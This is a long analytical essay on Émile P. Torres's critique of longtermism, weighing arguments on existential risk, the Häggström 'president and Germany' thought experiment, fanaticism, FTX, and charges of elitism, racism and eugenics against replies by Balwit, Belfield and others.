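# Émile P. Torres's critique of longtermism as elitist and dangerous

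## What longtermism claims and how Torres came to oppose it

Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-run future is a key moral priority of our time. It grew out of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find and fund the ways of doing the most good, and most of the philosophers who worked it out did so at Oxford. Émile P. Torres, an American philosopher and intellectual historian, defended the general idea in a book of 2017. Since 2021 they have argued, in magazine essays, online replies and a long scholarly history, that the view is elitist and could lead people to do terrible things. (Torres uses "they"; the texts up to 2021 appeared under the name Phil Torres.)

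### Three premises and a stronger claim

The usual argument starts from the premise that future people count. If someone leaves broken glass in a forest and a child steps on it, the cut is equally bad whether it happens in five years or 500. The second premise is that there may be very many future people. Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years. If humanity lasts for one per cent of that time, with about ten billion births a century, a quadrillion people are still to come, or about 10,000 for every person who has ever lived. Settling space would make the number much higher. Torres reported in Salon (2022) that the philosopher Nick Bostrom has put the possible number of digital people, minds running on computers, at a 1 followed by 58 zeros or more.

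The argument also depends on our being able to predictably affect how those lives go. Human extinction is the standard example because it is irreversible. Carbon dioxide emissions would also serve as an example, since some of the gas stays in the air for tens of thousands of years.

Much of longtermism draws on Bostrom's work, including "Astronomical Waste", a 2003 paper on how large the future could be. Nick Beckstead argued in his 2013 doctoral dissertation that what matters most is the path our descendants take over millions, billions and trillions of years. William MacAskill and Toby Ord, two founders of effective altruism, coined the word "longtermism" around 2017. Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) and MacAskill wrote *What We Owe the Future* (2022), both for general readers.

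MacAskill defines strong longtermism as the view that improving the long-term future is *the* key moral priority, rather than *a* key moral priority, as in plain longtermism. On the strong view, effects on the far future matter most when we judge our actions today. MacAskill and Hilary Greaves, another Oxford philosopher, argued for it in a paper whose wording differs between versions. One version, which Torres quotes in the Current Affairs essay *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (2021), treats the effects of the first hundred or even thousand years as little more than tie-breakers. In another, short-term effects matter mainly through what they lead to later. Plain longtermism is less drastic, and someone could hold it and still give most of their money to malaria charities.

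### What extinction would destroy

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, meaning the good futures still open to humanity. Bostrom introduced the term in 2002. Loss of potential is harder to identify than extinction, because we must first decide what a good future has to contain.

In *A Harmful Idea*, a line-by-line reply to a defender of longtermism, Torres says that Bostrom's original definition of existential catastrophe came straight out of transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to turn themselves into something better than human. On that definition, Torres argues, anything that stops us from creating a posthuman civilisation is an existential catastrophe. Torres's example is a world that decides against more advanced technology and settles into little green communities where everyone is friendly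 and owns a kitten, for as long as the Earth lasts, which would also count as a catastrophe.

Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, had already answered an earlier version of this complaint in *Response to Torres' 'The Case Against Longtermism'* (Belfield, 2021), which accepted many of the criticisms of Bostrom but denied that they applied to Ord. Ord proposes a "Long Reflection", a period in which humanity would work out what to do with its potential before it enhanced itself or settled much of space. If people then chose to stay human and stay on Earth, they would not necessarily have destroyed that potential. This seems a good answer as far as Ord goes. Ord plainly hopes for more than villages, and Torres likes to quote his phrase "vast and glorious", but Ord's definition of existential catastrophe doesn't depend on that hope. Torres's villagers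 also *decide* to live as they do, so the remaining disagreement is about whether they reflected enough first.

Derek Parfit, the Oxford philosopher under whom Ord studied, gave a reason to rank extinction above every other disaster. He compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everybody. Most people, he guessed, would see the larger moral difference between peace and the first war. In a passage that The New York Review of Books quotes, Parfit thought the difference between the two wars "very much greater", because killing the last one per cent would also eliminate the whole human future.

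Total utilitarianism directly implies that verdict. It holds that the best outcome is the one with the greatest sum of wellbeing, so adding happy people makes the world better. The absence of future people is therefore a loss as large as all the happiness they would have had. On a person-affecting view, by contrast, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist. Nothing can be bad for a person who is never conceived, so extinction is bad only to the extent that the last people suffer.

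Much of the quarrel depends on a question posed by Avital Balwit, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute and the defender of longtermism whom Torres was answering in *A Harmful Idea*. Balwit imagined everyone on Earth discovering that they were sterile, and asked whether, apart from the grief of those who wanted children, there would be anything bad about nobody being around to enjoy the good things in life. Balwit thinks there would be, but Torres wrote underneath, "No, there wouldn't."

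Longtermists don't strictly need the total view. Ord, for example, also bases our duties to the future on what past generations did for us. But the argument is simplest with the total view, and Torres can quote a sympathetic philosopher, Joseph Carlsmith, to that effect.

### From defender to critic

Torres came to the subject through eschatology, the study of beliefs about the end of the world. Their book *The End: What Science and Religion Tell Us About the Apocalypse* (2016) compared religious and secular prophecies and described the dangers of nuclear weapons, engineered organisms, nanotechnology and artificial intelligence.

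The next book, *Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2017), went further into ethics. In it, Torres surveyed existential risks from asteroids to superintelligent machines, compared strategies for reducing them, and argued that avoiding an existential catastrophe "should be among our highest moral priorities". Steven Umbrello reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* in *Phil Torres's Morality, Foresight, and Human Flourishing* (2018) and highlighted Torres's special interest in "agential risk", the part people play in causing such catastrophes. The word "longtermism" was barely used at the time, which is presumably why Torres later called the book a defence of "the general idea".

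Around 2019 Torres spent some months as a visiting scholar at Belfield's centre in Cambridge. Torres kept that connection after coming to oppose longtermism, and wrote a history of the field with SJ Beard, a researcher there. Their history, *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, traces a first wave of research to transhumanist and techno-utopian ideas and a second to longtermism.

The public break began in early 2021 with a self-published mini-book, *Were the Great Tragedies of History “Mere Ripples”?* The title quotes Bostrom, who wrote that even the worst catastrophes so far are "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". The mini-book was out by 8 March, when Belfield posted the reply to it, and Torres said the critique had been a year in coming. Torres aimed it at longtermism "of the Bostrom / Toby Ord variety" and warned that this ideology could be extremely dangerous. Some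 readers could not tell whether the target was longtermism, utilitarianism or Bostrom. Torres told one of them that it was "Bostromism", made up chiefly of total utilitarianism and transhumanism. Torres was still writing as a reformer, however, and the mini-book closes with the hope that it will help to *rehabilitate* longtermism and the study of existential risk.

That did not last the year. In the July *Current Affairs* essay, Torres called longtermism "an immensely dangerous ideology" and likened it to a secular religion. In October, in *Against longtermism*, an essay for the online magazine *Aeon*, Torres wrote as "a former longtermist" and described the worldview as "quite possibly the most dangerous secular belief system in the world today". In an August 2022 essay for the news site Salon, Torres turned from the doctrine to the community that produced it. Torres sets out their own view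 of whether human extinction would be bad in *Human Extinction: A History of the Science and Ethics of Annihilation*, which Routledge published in July 2023 with a 2024 copyright date.

In 2017 Torres ranked the avoidance of existential catastrophe among our highest moral priorities, but in *A Harmful Idea* they objected to the category itself. Torres pointed out that it includes both a nuclear war in which nine billion people starve and a future in which humanity lives well at roughly today's level of technology for 800 million years and then dies with dignity. They called the definition "outrageous" and said it was "deeply flawed" for a framework to make reducing existential risk the top global priority while leaving out most climate change.

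The two positions differ more in tone than in logic. Torres could keep the 2017 sentence by narrowing the definition of "existential catastrophe", and they partly do so when they say that climate change *is* an existential risk on a more reasonable definition. They also still worried about extinction. In the same reply, they put its probability at perhaps 15 to 25 per cent this century and expect that figure to grow. But Torres gave up the idea that failing to become posthuman, or to fill space with people, should be classed with extinction as an existential catastrophe.

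### The reasons Torres gives

In the *Aeon* essay, Torres argues that putting the fulfilment of humanity's potential above everything else makes it more likely that actual people, alive now or soon, will suffer extreme harm, because present disasters look tiny beside a big enough future. On this cosmic view, a climate catastrophe that cut the population by three quarters for two thousand years would matter about as much as a stubbed toe at the age of two matters to a man of ninety. Torres uses this comparison to show where the reasoning leads, and the essay cites no longtermist who accepts it.

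Torres also has a historical reason for opposing longtermism. In *The Future of Earth*, an Inverse interview that touched on past utopian movements, Torres said that such movements had the same structure of reasoning, in which utopia is just over the horizon and you are standing in the way. Torres fears a true believer in longtermism who thinks the catastrophe has arrived. This fear is close to the idea of agential risk in the 2017 book. Torres had long been asking what sort of person might bring about a disaster, and by now their answer included longtermists.

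Torres's complaint about how the community treats dissent is harder to assess. In Current Affairs, they wrote that three colleagues had withdrawn from joint work under pressure from longtermists after Torres self-published a short critique. The essay does not name the colleagues, so readers have only Torres's account. Even if it is accurate, it reflects badly on some longtermists but does not affect whether the three premises are true.

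Another of Torres's reasons does challenge a premise. In a May 2023 interview with Current Affairs, *Why Effective Altruism and “Longtermism” Are Toxic Ideologies*, Torres said that we are "absolutely clueless" about what the world will be like in a thousand or a million years, and should therefore work on things we do understand, such as poverty and climate change. This objection has some force against trying to steer the distant future in detail, but much less against trying to prevent extinction, because we can know that extinction would be permanent without forecasting what the world will be like in a million years. Torres also can't press the point too hard, because their 2021 essay relies on our knowing that climate change will harm people hundreds or thousands of years from now.

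### "Care about the long term"

Torres called themselves a former longtermist in October 2021, but their reply to Balwit both accepts and rejects the label. Torres first writes, "I would refer to myself as a 'longtermist'", though not the sort whose reasoning could justify a nuclear attack on Germany (a thought experiment of the Swedish scholar Olle Häggström). Later they give one of "the fundamental reasons that I am not a 'longtermist'".

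That second remark comes with a trolley problem. A runaway trolley is heading down an empty track. Throwing a switch would send it down another track, where it would kill one person. For complicated causal reasons, if no one throws the switch, five people who might have been born never will be. Torres supposes that Beckstead would throw the switch, but doesn't quote him saying so. A longtermist could believe that five extra lives make the world better and still deny that we may kill for them. The case does make Torres's own view clear enough, which is that throwing the switch would take everything from one person for the sake of five who would lose nothing by never existing.

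Torres still accepts that future people matter, as another pair of cases in the reply shows. Joey hides a bomb in Manhattan that will kill a million people in a thousand years. Suzy builds a technology that will prevent a million happy people from being born a thousand years from now. If only total wellbeing counts, and the totals match, Joey and Suzy have done equally badly. Torres thinks Joey has done something dreadful and Suzy nothing comparable, and the thousand-year delay doesn't change that judgment. In the Current Affairs essay, Torres says outright that we should care equally about people whenever they live, and make sacrifices for them.

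The two uses of the label are consistent. Torres accepts that future people count, in the sense that our nuclear waste should not burden anyone who *happens* to be alive 5,000 years from now. They reject the further duty to make sure that as many happy people as possible exist. Their slogan is "Care about the long term, I like to say, but don't be a longtermist." *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* (Read and Torres 2023), an essay Torres wrote with the British philosopher Rupert Read, goes further and argues that longtermism is at odds with long-term thinking.

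Torres has a fair complaint about how longtermists introduce their view. "Future people matter" sounds like a remark about people who will exist anyway, and most newcomers will agree with it without thinking they have endorsed any view about how many people there should be. But Balwit's definition requires only that the long-term future be *a* key priority, and Torres's own position could meet it.

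The middle position has its own well-known difficulty, which Parfit called the non-identity problem. Large policies change who meets whom and when they have children, and so which people exist a century or two later. If we go on burning coal, most of the people who grow up in the hotter world would never have existed had we stopped. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say that the burning was worse *for them*. The problem applies directly to climate change, the case Torres cares about most. Torres told Balwit that they were "well-aware of the problems with person-affecting views" and offered to discuss them, but did not do so in the reply.

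Torres could avoid this difficulty by holding that whoever lives in the future should live well, without holding that there should be more of them. That position would fit what Torres says about nuclear waste. Torres would then share one of MacAskill's aims in *What We Owe the Future*, making civilisation better while it lasts, which the book separates from making it last longer.

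## The charge that longtermism could justify atrocities

Torres makes the fullest version of this charge in the *Aeon* essay. They argue that what longtermists call humanity's "potential" combines transhumanism, the settlement of space, and an ethic close to total utilitarianism. On this view, a humanity that fulfilled its potential would consist mostly of digital posthumans living in computer simulations across the reachable universe, and the value of so many lives would be astronomical. Torres asks what actions would be ruled out if nothing mattered more than reaching this future.

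### What "potential" has to include

In *Response to recent criticisms of longtermism*, the post that provoked *A Harmful Idea*, Balwit disputes the first step of this argument. Balwit writes that longtermists use "potential" to mean primarily the sentient beings who could exist, and that transhumanism is a fringe view among longtermists. Torres had quoted Bostrom and Ord to show that both want us to become posthuman, but Bostrom writes of avoiding the "permanent foreclosure" of such a change, and Ord of not "forever preserving humanity as it is now". Balwit, much like Belfield on Ord, fairly reads both as defending a choice that future people should make for themselves.

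The dispute matters less to the atrocity charge than either side suggests, because the charge doesn't depend on counting posthumans. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), Greaves and MacAskill give several estimates of how many people will live in the future. Their main estimate is 10^24. Their most cautious is 10^14, which assumes that humanity stays on Earth, never creates digital minds and lasts a million years, with ten billion lives a century. They then calculate the expected value of reducing the risk of extinction by multiplying the number of future lives by the change in probability. On the most cautious estimate, reducing the risk by one millionth of one percentage point (10^-8) would save a million lives in expectation.

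Belfield had already said, in defence of longtermism, that the case for it holds even if we never leave Earth. This also means that Torres can make the charge without relying on transhumanism or space travel, because the number of future people would still be very large.

Torres uses a larger number in the *Aeon* essay, 10^54 conscious beings, but gets it slightly wrong. In "Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority" (2013), Bostrom gives 10^54 as the number of life-years experienced by emulated brains, which he converts to 10^52 lives of ordinary length. This hundredfold error doesn't affect the argument, since even a factor of a trillion would hardly matter to it.

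In *A Harmful Idea*, Torres goes further and says that the right number is infinity, because some physicists have speculated that our descendants could escape the death of this universe by tunnelling into another. This is a serious problem for longtermists, as Torres says, but it is also a problem for the charge that longtermism could justify atrocities. If any chance of an endless future has infinite expected value, then bombing a country and leaving it alone both have infinite expected value, and comparing expected values no longer gives a reason to choose one over the other.

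### The president and Germany

Torres's best example comes from Olle Häggström's book *Here Be Dragons* (2016). Häggström imagines the head of the CIA telling the US president that a lunatic somewhere in Germany is building a doomsday weapon and has a one-in-a-million chance of wiping out humanity. Nobody knows who or where the lunatic is. Häggström worries that a president who accepted Bostrom's argument and did the arithmetic might decide to kill everyone in Germany.

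The arithmetic holds even on the most cautious estimate of 10^14 lives, since one millionth of that is 100 million, more than Germany's population of about 84 million. In *‘Before It’s Too Late, Buddy’*, a 2023 essay for Truthdig, Torres dates their first worry about what the movement's ideas might "justify" to reading Häggström's book in 2018, when they still counted themselves part of the movement.

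We can also turn the sum round and ask how likely the lunatic's success would have to be before killing 84 million people saved more lives than it cost. The answer depends on whose lives we count:

| Lives at stake | Chance of extinction at which the killing breaks even |
|---|---|
| 8 billion (people alive now) | about 1 in 95 |
| 10^14 (cautious estimate) | about 1 in 1.2 million |
| 10^18 (low estimate) | about 1 in 12 billion |
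| 10^24 (main estimate) | about 1 in 12 quadrillion |

The first row counts only people alive today. Someone who cared only about them, and did whatever saved the most lives in expectation, would still destroy Germany to remove a two per cent threat. So the readiness to kill comes from the rule of maximising expected value, and Belfield is right that the charge is an old objection to consequentialism in general (the family of theories that judge acts only by their results).

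But longtermism makes the old problem much worse. Extinction threats with a probability of at least one in 95 within a single country are hopefully rare, but a threat of one in 12 quadrillion could be found in almost any country on almost any day.

A longtermist might answer that the president has overlooked the risk that a full-scale nuclear attack could itself start a wider war. On the cautious estimate, the attack gains only 16 million lives on balance, so it would be a mistake if it raised the risk of extinction by more than about one in six million, which it surely would. This is a good reason for a calculating president to hold back, but it's a strange one, because the deaths of 84 million Germans have almost nothing to do with it. If Häggström stipulated that the attack carried no further risk, the objection would no longer apply, and the calculation would favor killing them.

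Most people think the president may not do it, whatever the sum. Philosophers call such a limit a side-constraint, and Greaves and MacAskill allow for it. They argue that we ought to choose a nearly best option when the stakes are very high, the personal sacrifice is fairly small and the option violates no serious side-constraint. They have in mind choices such as where to donate and which career to take. In a footnote they ask whether their argument could justify atrocities, taking the guillotine as their test case, and give two reasons why it could not. The first is that constraints this serious are plausibly absolute, or nearly so. The second is that there is almost always another way to do about as much good, as France could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

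The second reason is sensible advice for real presidents, but it doesn't help with Häggström's case, which he set up so that no alternative would work. The first reason does help, but how much depends on what "nearly" means. On the main estimate, removing the lunatic's one-in-a-million chance saves 10^18 lives in expectation, or about 12 billion for each German killed. A constraint that yields when a million lives are saved for each one taken would yield here. Greaves and MacAskill add that overriding such a constraint takes more than goodness in expectation, which would block this argument, but they don't say what more it takes. Torres could fairly complain that what makes the theory safe is in a footnote.

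### Long odds

Some longtermists would rather reject the calculation because the probability is so small. In decision theory, fanaticism means letting a tiny chance of an enormous gain outweigh a certain large good. The Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper gives the example of spending $1 billion on making superintelligent AI safe, for a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe, when the same money would almost certainly help many people now.

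One of Greaves and MacAskill's two replies borrows an argument from Beckstead and Teruji Thomas. Someone who is certain to get a modest benefit is offered a gamble with a very slightly lower chance of a much bigger benefit, then another such gamble, and so on. If every step is an improvement, the last gamble, with its minute chance of a gigantic prize, is better than the certain benefit. To avoid that result, we must say that at some step no prize, however large, could make up for a tiny drop in probability, which is also hard to believe.

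Their other reply is that the probabilities aren't so tiny. Cycling 35 miles carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death, and people don't consider it fanatical to wear a helmet. They concede that this argument works better for societies than for individuals, since by their figures a $10,000 donation might cut the risk by only one in ten billion. They also list fanaticism among the weakest points of their case.

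The helmet reply reasonably defends spending money, but it does not answer Häggström's example. The lunatic's chance of success is also one in a million, which is large enough to act on by the cyclist's standard.

Torres says in the *Aeon* essay that some longtermists embrace fanaticism. Balwit objects that Torres cites a single paper and ignores several that treat fanaticism as a serious problem. The word also causes confusion, because a fanatic in the technical sense could give away everything to track asteroids and never hurt anyone. A philosopher can defend this kind of fanaticism without holding the further belief needed to justify bombing Germany, which is that we may do anything to people for a large enough gain.

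Belfield responded differently. Torres had objected in the mini-book to treating a drop in risk from 0.001 to 0.0001 per cent as if it saved thousands of lives, and Belfield agreed that Bostrom's early work framed the issue in this counterintuitive way. Ord doesn't need to, because he puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at about one in six. Belfield thought that good policy, such as strong arms control, might cut the risk by 1 to 10 per cent.

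With eight billion people alive, lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save 80 million present lives in expectation, before counting anyone in the future. Ord's case for reducing this risk also does not depend on total utilitarianism.

This is a good defence of most of what longtermists fund, but it doesn't answer the Germany example. Eighty million is nearly Germany's population, so even a president who considered only people alive today could be tempted by the same trade if the threat were as large as the ones Ord describes.

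### The view and its authors

Balwit's other main complaint is that Torres quotes Bostrom selectively. Torres quotes Bostrom as saying that priorities one to four should be to reduce existential risk, but leaves out the opening words, "For standard utilitarians". Torres also quotes Bostrom's description of a recoverable catastrophe as "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind", but omits the next line, where Bostrom suggests that we should perhaps view both kinds of disaster as unimaginably bad.

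Torres answers that the target is the view Bostrom sets out, regardless of who holds it, and that the words "unimaginably bad" make no difference to Bostrom's framework. Torres is largely right on the second point, since Bostrom's ranking of priorities would be the same without that line. The first omission is harder to excuse, because if the conclusion holds only for standard utilitarians, it is an objection only to them, and Balwit is a longtermist but not a standard utilitarian.

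Torres bases this answer on the principle that something is wrong with a theory if it implies we should kill babies, even if there are practical reasons never to do it. They apply the same principle to a passage by Beckstead on saving lives in rich and poor countries. Philosophers often test theories this way, and the Germany case does count against any version of longtermism without side-constraints. But a theory can be false without being dangerous, and to show that this one is dangerous, Torres needs to show that there are people who would act on it.

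Peter Singer, a utilitarian who inspired effective altruists, partly agreed with Torres. In a 2021 column that Torres quotes, Singer credited Torres with pointing out that longtermism can shrink present problems "to almost nothing" and provide a rationale for doing almost anything to help humanity survive and spread beyond Earth. He compared this to Lenin's and Stalin's use of Marx. Singer did not accuse living longtermists of wanting atrocities, and he still favoured reducing extinction risk, preferably in ways that also help people now.

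### Surveillance and pre-emption

Two of Bostrom's proposals are closer to real policy than the bombing of Germany. In 2002 he wrote that states should be ready, as a last resort, to take pre-emptive action against a country that was about to endanger everyone. "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" (2019) imagines that anyone could build a nuclear weapon at home with simple materials. It argues that civilisation could survive such a discovery only with extremely effective policing, perhaps by making everyone wear a device with cameras and microphones, an idea Torres finds horrifying.

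Belfield replies that Bostrom has misjudged the threat. Nuclear weapons, biological weapons and climate change have come mainly from militaries and large companies, so we should watch those, and spying on everybody would bring too little benefit to be worth it. This is persuasive for the world as it is, but it would not be if people could make nuclear bombs at home. In that case, though, many people who had never thought about the far future would also want mass surveillance.

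Torres would rather we didn't invent such things. The *Aeon* essay ends by calling longtermism self-defeating, because it favours the advanced technology that Torres thinks will probably kill us. Balwit agrees that technology is dangerous, and says that many longtermists would slow it down if they could. Since they can't do so alone, they try to get protective technologies developed before dangerous ones.

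### From theory to action

Balwit jokes that if we treated all philosophy papers as practical advice, we would worry about letting philosophers near trolleys. Torres replies that the study of existential risk has an activist side and has reached some very powerful people, including Elon Musk. Torres has the stronger argument, because Greaves and MacAskill are giving advice when they say that we ought to be doing much more for the far future than we do now.

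Balwit also gives reasons to trust longtermists. Many donate regularly, many avoid meat, their organisations publish warnings against doing harm for good ends, and they take seriously the possibility that their moral theory is mistaken. Balwit concedes that utopian ideologies have led to terrible crimes and that it is an open question whether longtermism is more prone to this than others. *A Harmful Idea* breaks off before this part of the post, so Torres doesn't answer it there.

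In the Current Affairs essay, Torres makes a milder claim, that longtermists give themselves a "moral excuse" to dismiss or minimise future atrocities. This is easier to believe than the scenario in which a president bombs Germany on the basis of a calculation, because it requires only officials or donors who have decided that their attention belongs elsewhere.

The Truthdig essay cites Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as evidence that people might do worse. He argued in *Time* in 2023 that governments should halt large AI training runs and be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Torres saw this as extremism entering mainstream politics. But Yudkowsky's stated reason was that everyone now alive would otherwise die. Someone with a person-affecting view could reach the same conclusion, so the example is more informative about belief in imminent extinction than about longtermism.

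The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 is better evidence. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading funder of longtermist work, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen had asked him about a game with a 51 per cent chance of doubling the world's value and a 49 per cent chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, and keep playing. Ten rounds would raise the expected value by about 22 per cent, but the chance that anything still existed would be about one in 840. At the trial his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that Bankman-Fried did not think rules against lying and stealing could be justified on utilitarian grounds.

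Torres took FTX's collapse as an example of the reasoning they had warned about, in which a grand enough end justifies the means. MacAskill, who had advised Bankman-Fried's charitable fund, wrote within days that anyone who had committed fraud had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, and pointed to passages in *What We Owe the Future* against doing harm for the greater good. Bankman-Fried may simply have been covering his losses. Still, Balwit had cited published warnings as a safeguard, and they did not restrain one of the movement's biggest donors.

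The philosopher Alice Crary argued in *The toxic ideology of longtermism* (2023) that the scandal had not done enough damage to longtermism, which was still well funded, and that critics therefore needed to challenge its theory. She traced the problem to consequentialism, which she said longtermists lean towards despite insisting on moral uncertainty.

Some of the theorists have since become more careful about how far their arguments reach. In *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism*, a chapter in a 2025 Oxford collection, Greaves and Tarsney distinguish minimal longtermism, which the standard arguments support, from expansive longtermism, on which nearly every choice we make would turn on its effects on the far future. Minimal longtermism covers only a few risks and a few decisions, mostly about where to put extra money and effort. Häggström's president would need the expansive kind, and Greaves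 and Tarsney reach no firm conclusion about which is more plausible.

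## The charge that longtermism serves the rich

On Greaves and Tarsney's minimal version, longtermism is mostly advice about where to put extra money and effort. If that is right, it matters who gets less when people follow the advice, and Torres thinks it is the world's poor. Torres makes this accusation throughout the 2021 Current Affairs essay and the Salon essays from 2022. It combines three claims, any of which could be true while the others were false: that longtermist theory ranks saving the rich above saving the poor; that it gives wealthy people an excuse not to deal with present problems, above all climate change; and that a narrow, well-funded group controls the debate.

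### Lives in rich and poor countries

Torres's evidence for the ranking is a short passage in Nick Beckstead's dissertation, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013). Beckstead begins with the example of curing a child of blindness. Besides having a better life, the child grows up to be more productive, the parents have more free time, and the school spends less. These changes help other people, who go on to help others. Beckstead calls these later consequences ripple effects. Many economies have grown steadily for two centuries, so a small early gain may compound until it far exceeds the benefit to the child.

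Beckstead came to think that reducing suffering on factory farms mattered much less, compared with other causes, because it does little to shape the far future. Torres quotes his next example. Because richer countries have more innovation and more productive workers, it seemed "more plausible" to Beckstead that saving a life there is "substantially more important" than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

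Beckstead doesn't think that rich people's lives are worth more in themselves, and Torres doesn't accuse him of thinking so. The ranking is like vaccinating nurses first in an epidemic because they will save others, which few people find offensive. Such a ranking is more disturbing when the people who come first are always the richer ones. Within a single country, the same reasoning would favour the engineer over the cleaner.

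Balwit replied that other things are not equal, because donations achieve much more in poor countries. Beckstead evidently knew this. He had been director of research at Giving What We Can, which began by raising money to fight global poverty, and a summer analyst at the charity evaluator GiveWell (Muehlhauser 2013, *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*).

We can check how far Balwit's reply answers the charge by comparing the cost of saving a life in poor and rich countries. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* puts it at between $3,500, for vitamin A supplements, and $5,500, for malaria nets. These are averages for grants made from 2022 to 2024, and GiveWell's regularly updated guide to its figures (GiveWell, 2021) warns that such estimates are often highly uncertain. Rich countries have no comparable set of estimates, but the US Department of Transportation values a life at more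 than $13 million when it assesses safety measures. That is what the department will pay, not the lowest price available, so the table also includes two lower figures for rich countries. For a poor country, the table uses $4,500 per life saved.

| Cost of saving one life in a rich country | Lives the same money saves in a poor country |
|---|---|
| $100,000 | about 22 |
| $1 million | about 222 |
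| $13 million | about 2,900 |

Beckstead thinks the ripple effects of saving a life may dwarf the value of the life itself. If they do, then at $1 million a life, the ripple effects of saving someone in the rich country would have to be about 222 times as large as those in the poor country to justify the choice. If the ripple effects in the poor country were only as large as the direct benefit, those in the rich country would have to be about 443 times as large.

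Nobody knows the true ratio. One crude guess is that ripple effects rise in line with output per head, which is very roughly 80 times higher in the United States than in Burkina Faso. On that guess, a donor should still choose Burkina Faso unless they can save an American for less than about $360,000. Most hospital treatment and road safety probably costs more than that per life saved, but a cheap scheme to help smokers quit might cost less (though it would mostly save older people, who have fewer working years left). So Balwit's reply is right about most cases, but it depends on prices, and GiveWell expects its own programmes to become less cost-effective over time.

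Longtermism itself creates a bigger problem for Beckstead's passage. Longtermists think the worst dangers of this century come from advanced technology, and innovation in rich countries mostly produces advanced technology. Faster innovation could therefore make the far future worse. Beckstead concedes in the same chapter that nobody knows how far the ripple effects of ordinary actions extend, or how positive they are. If so, he had little basis for the word "substantially".

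Balwit also says that the passage has no clear practical consequences, which is hard to reconcile with the example just before it, where Beckstead downgraded a real cause on the same grounds. But Torres overstates how widely longtermists share Beckstead's conclusion. In Current Affairs, they say Hilary Greaves has also explicitly endorsed it, because Greaves said in an interview that "something else" may be even better than transferring resources to the global poor. In August 2022, Torres wrote in Salon that this meant transferring wealth in the opposite direction. Three months later, in Salon's *What the Sam Bankman-Fried debacle can teach us about "longtermism"* (2022), Torres quoted more of the interview, which shows that Greaves meant reducing the risk of human extinction. That would still leave less for the poor, but it isn't a proposal to tax them for the benefit of the rich.

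### "White supremacy"

In Current Affairs, Torres mentions the criticism that longtermism supports "what Frances Lee Ansley calls white supremacy". Ansley, an American legal scholar, used the term for a political, economic and cultural system in which white people hold most of the power and resources and institutions keep reproducing that dominance, whether or not anyone intends it. Torres said they reached their conclusion after showing Beckstead's chapter to an academic who works on the subject, and urged readers to do the same.

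Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, then co-director of the Cambridge centre that Torres had visited, objected that most people take "white supremacy" to mean the belief that white people are superior and ought to rule. Torres had given the academic definition in the 2021 mini-book, but the magazine essay gives only Ansley's name. The essay should have included the definition, because the charge is serious and general readers could hardly be expected to look it up.

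The charge is doubtful even in Ansley's sense. Rich countries are not the same as white ones, and Beckstead's argument would favour a life in Seoul over a life in rural Moldova. Belfield pointed out that longtermists may well pay scientists in the developed world, but that they do so to benefit future generations, just as a donor might pay an Oxford laboratory to develop a malaria vaccine. A large share of the people born later this century will be African, and they would lose as much from extinction as anyone.

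Torres makes a stronger point in saying that many countries are poor because of colonialism. Someone who takes today's productivity as given and uses it to decide whom to save disadvantages the victims of colonialism a second time. Beckstead says at the outset that he is asking only which outcomes are best and is leaving questions of justice aside. That is a fair way to limit a dissertation, but nobody should choose whom to help on the basis of outcomes alone.

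### Eugenics

In the August 2022 Salon essay, Torres also argues that longtermism has inherited ideas from eugenics. Torres points out that Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962. Bostrom's list of existential risks included "dysgenic pressures", the possibility that less intelligent people might have more children than others. He and his colleague Carl Shulman estimated that picking the most promising of ten embryos, growing ten more from its cells, and repeating this ten times could add up to 130 IQ points. MacAskill suggests in *What We Owe the Future* that cloning or genetically engineering brilliant researchers could keep technology advancing if the population shrank.

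Balwit answers that medicine also has a dark past, including experiments on prisoners of war, and that we don't condemn every doctor for it. This answers the point about Huxley, but it works less well for embryo selection, because choosing embryos for intelligence revives one of the eugenicists' aims, even if parents rather than governments do the choosing. Torres leaves out that Bostrom went on to play down the danger of dysgenic pressures, because he thought evolution was too slow to have much effect before other developments made the question irrelevant.

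The charge gained force in January 2023, when Bostrom apologised for an email from the mid-1990s, as Gault and Pearson (2023) reported in *Prominent AI Philosopher and ‘Father’ of Longtermism Sent Very Racist Email*. In the email, he had written that Black people were less intelligent than white people and had used a racial slur. This is a reason to be suspicious of Bostrom's remarks about intelligence, but not to doubt that future people count or that there may be very many of them.

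### Climate change and the wealthy

Torres opens the Current Affairs essay with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has funded much of the research on existential risk. Tallinn told CNBC in late 2020 that climate change "is not going to be an existential risk unless there's a runaway scenario", in which warming feeds on itself as it probably did on Venus. In *The Precipice*, Ord likewise puts the chance of an existential catastrophe at about 1 in 1,000 from climate change, compared with 1 in 10 from artificial intelligence.

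Torres thinks this is just what rich people want to hear. Wealthy countries and individuals caused most of the warming and will suffer least from it, and longtermism gives them a moral reason to focus on something else. Bostrom warned donors against frittering money away on "feel-good projects of suboptimal efficacy". Peter Singer took that phrase to include helping the global poor and found it harsh. According to Salon, Sam Bankman-Fried told the New Yorker that he had never been interested in helping the global poor and was committed to longtermism instead.

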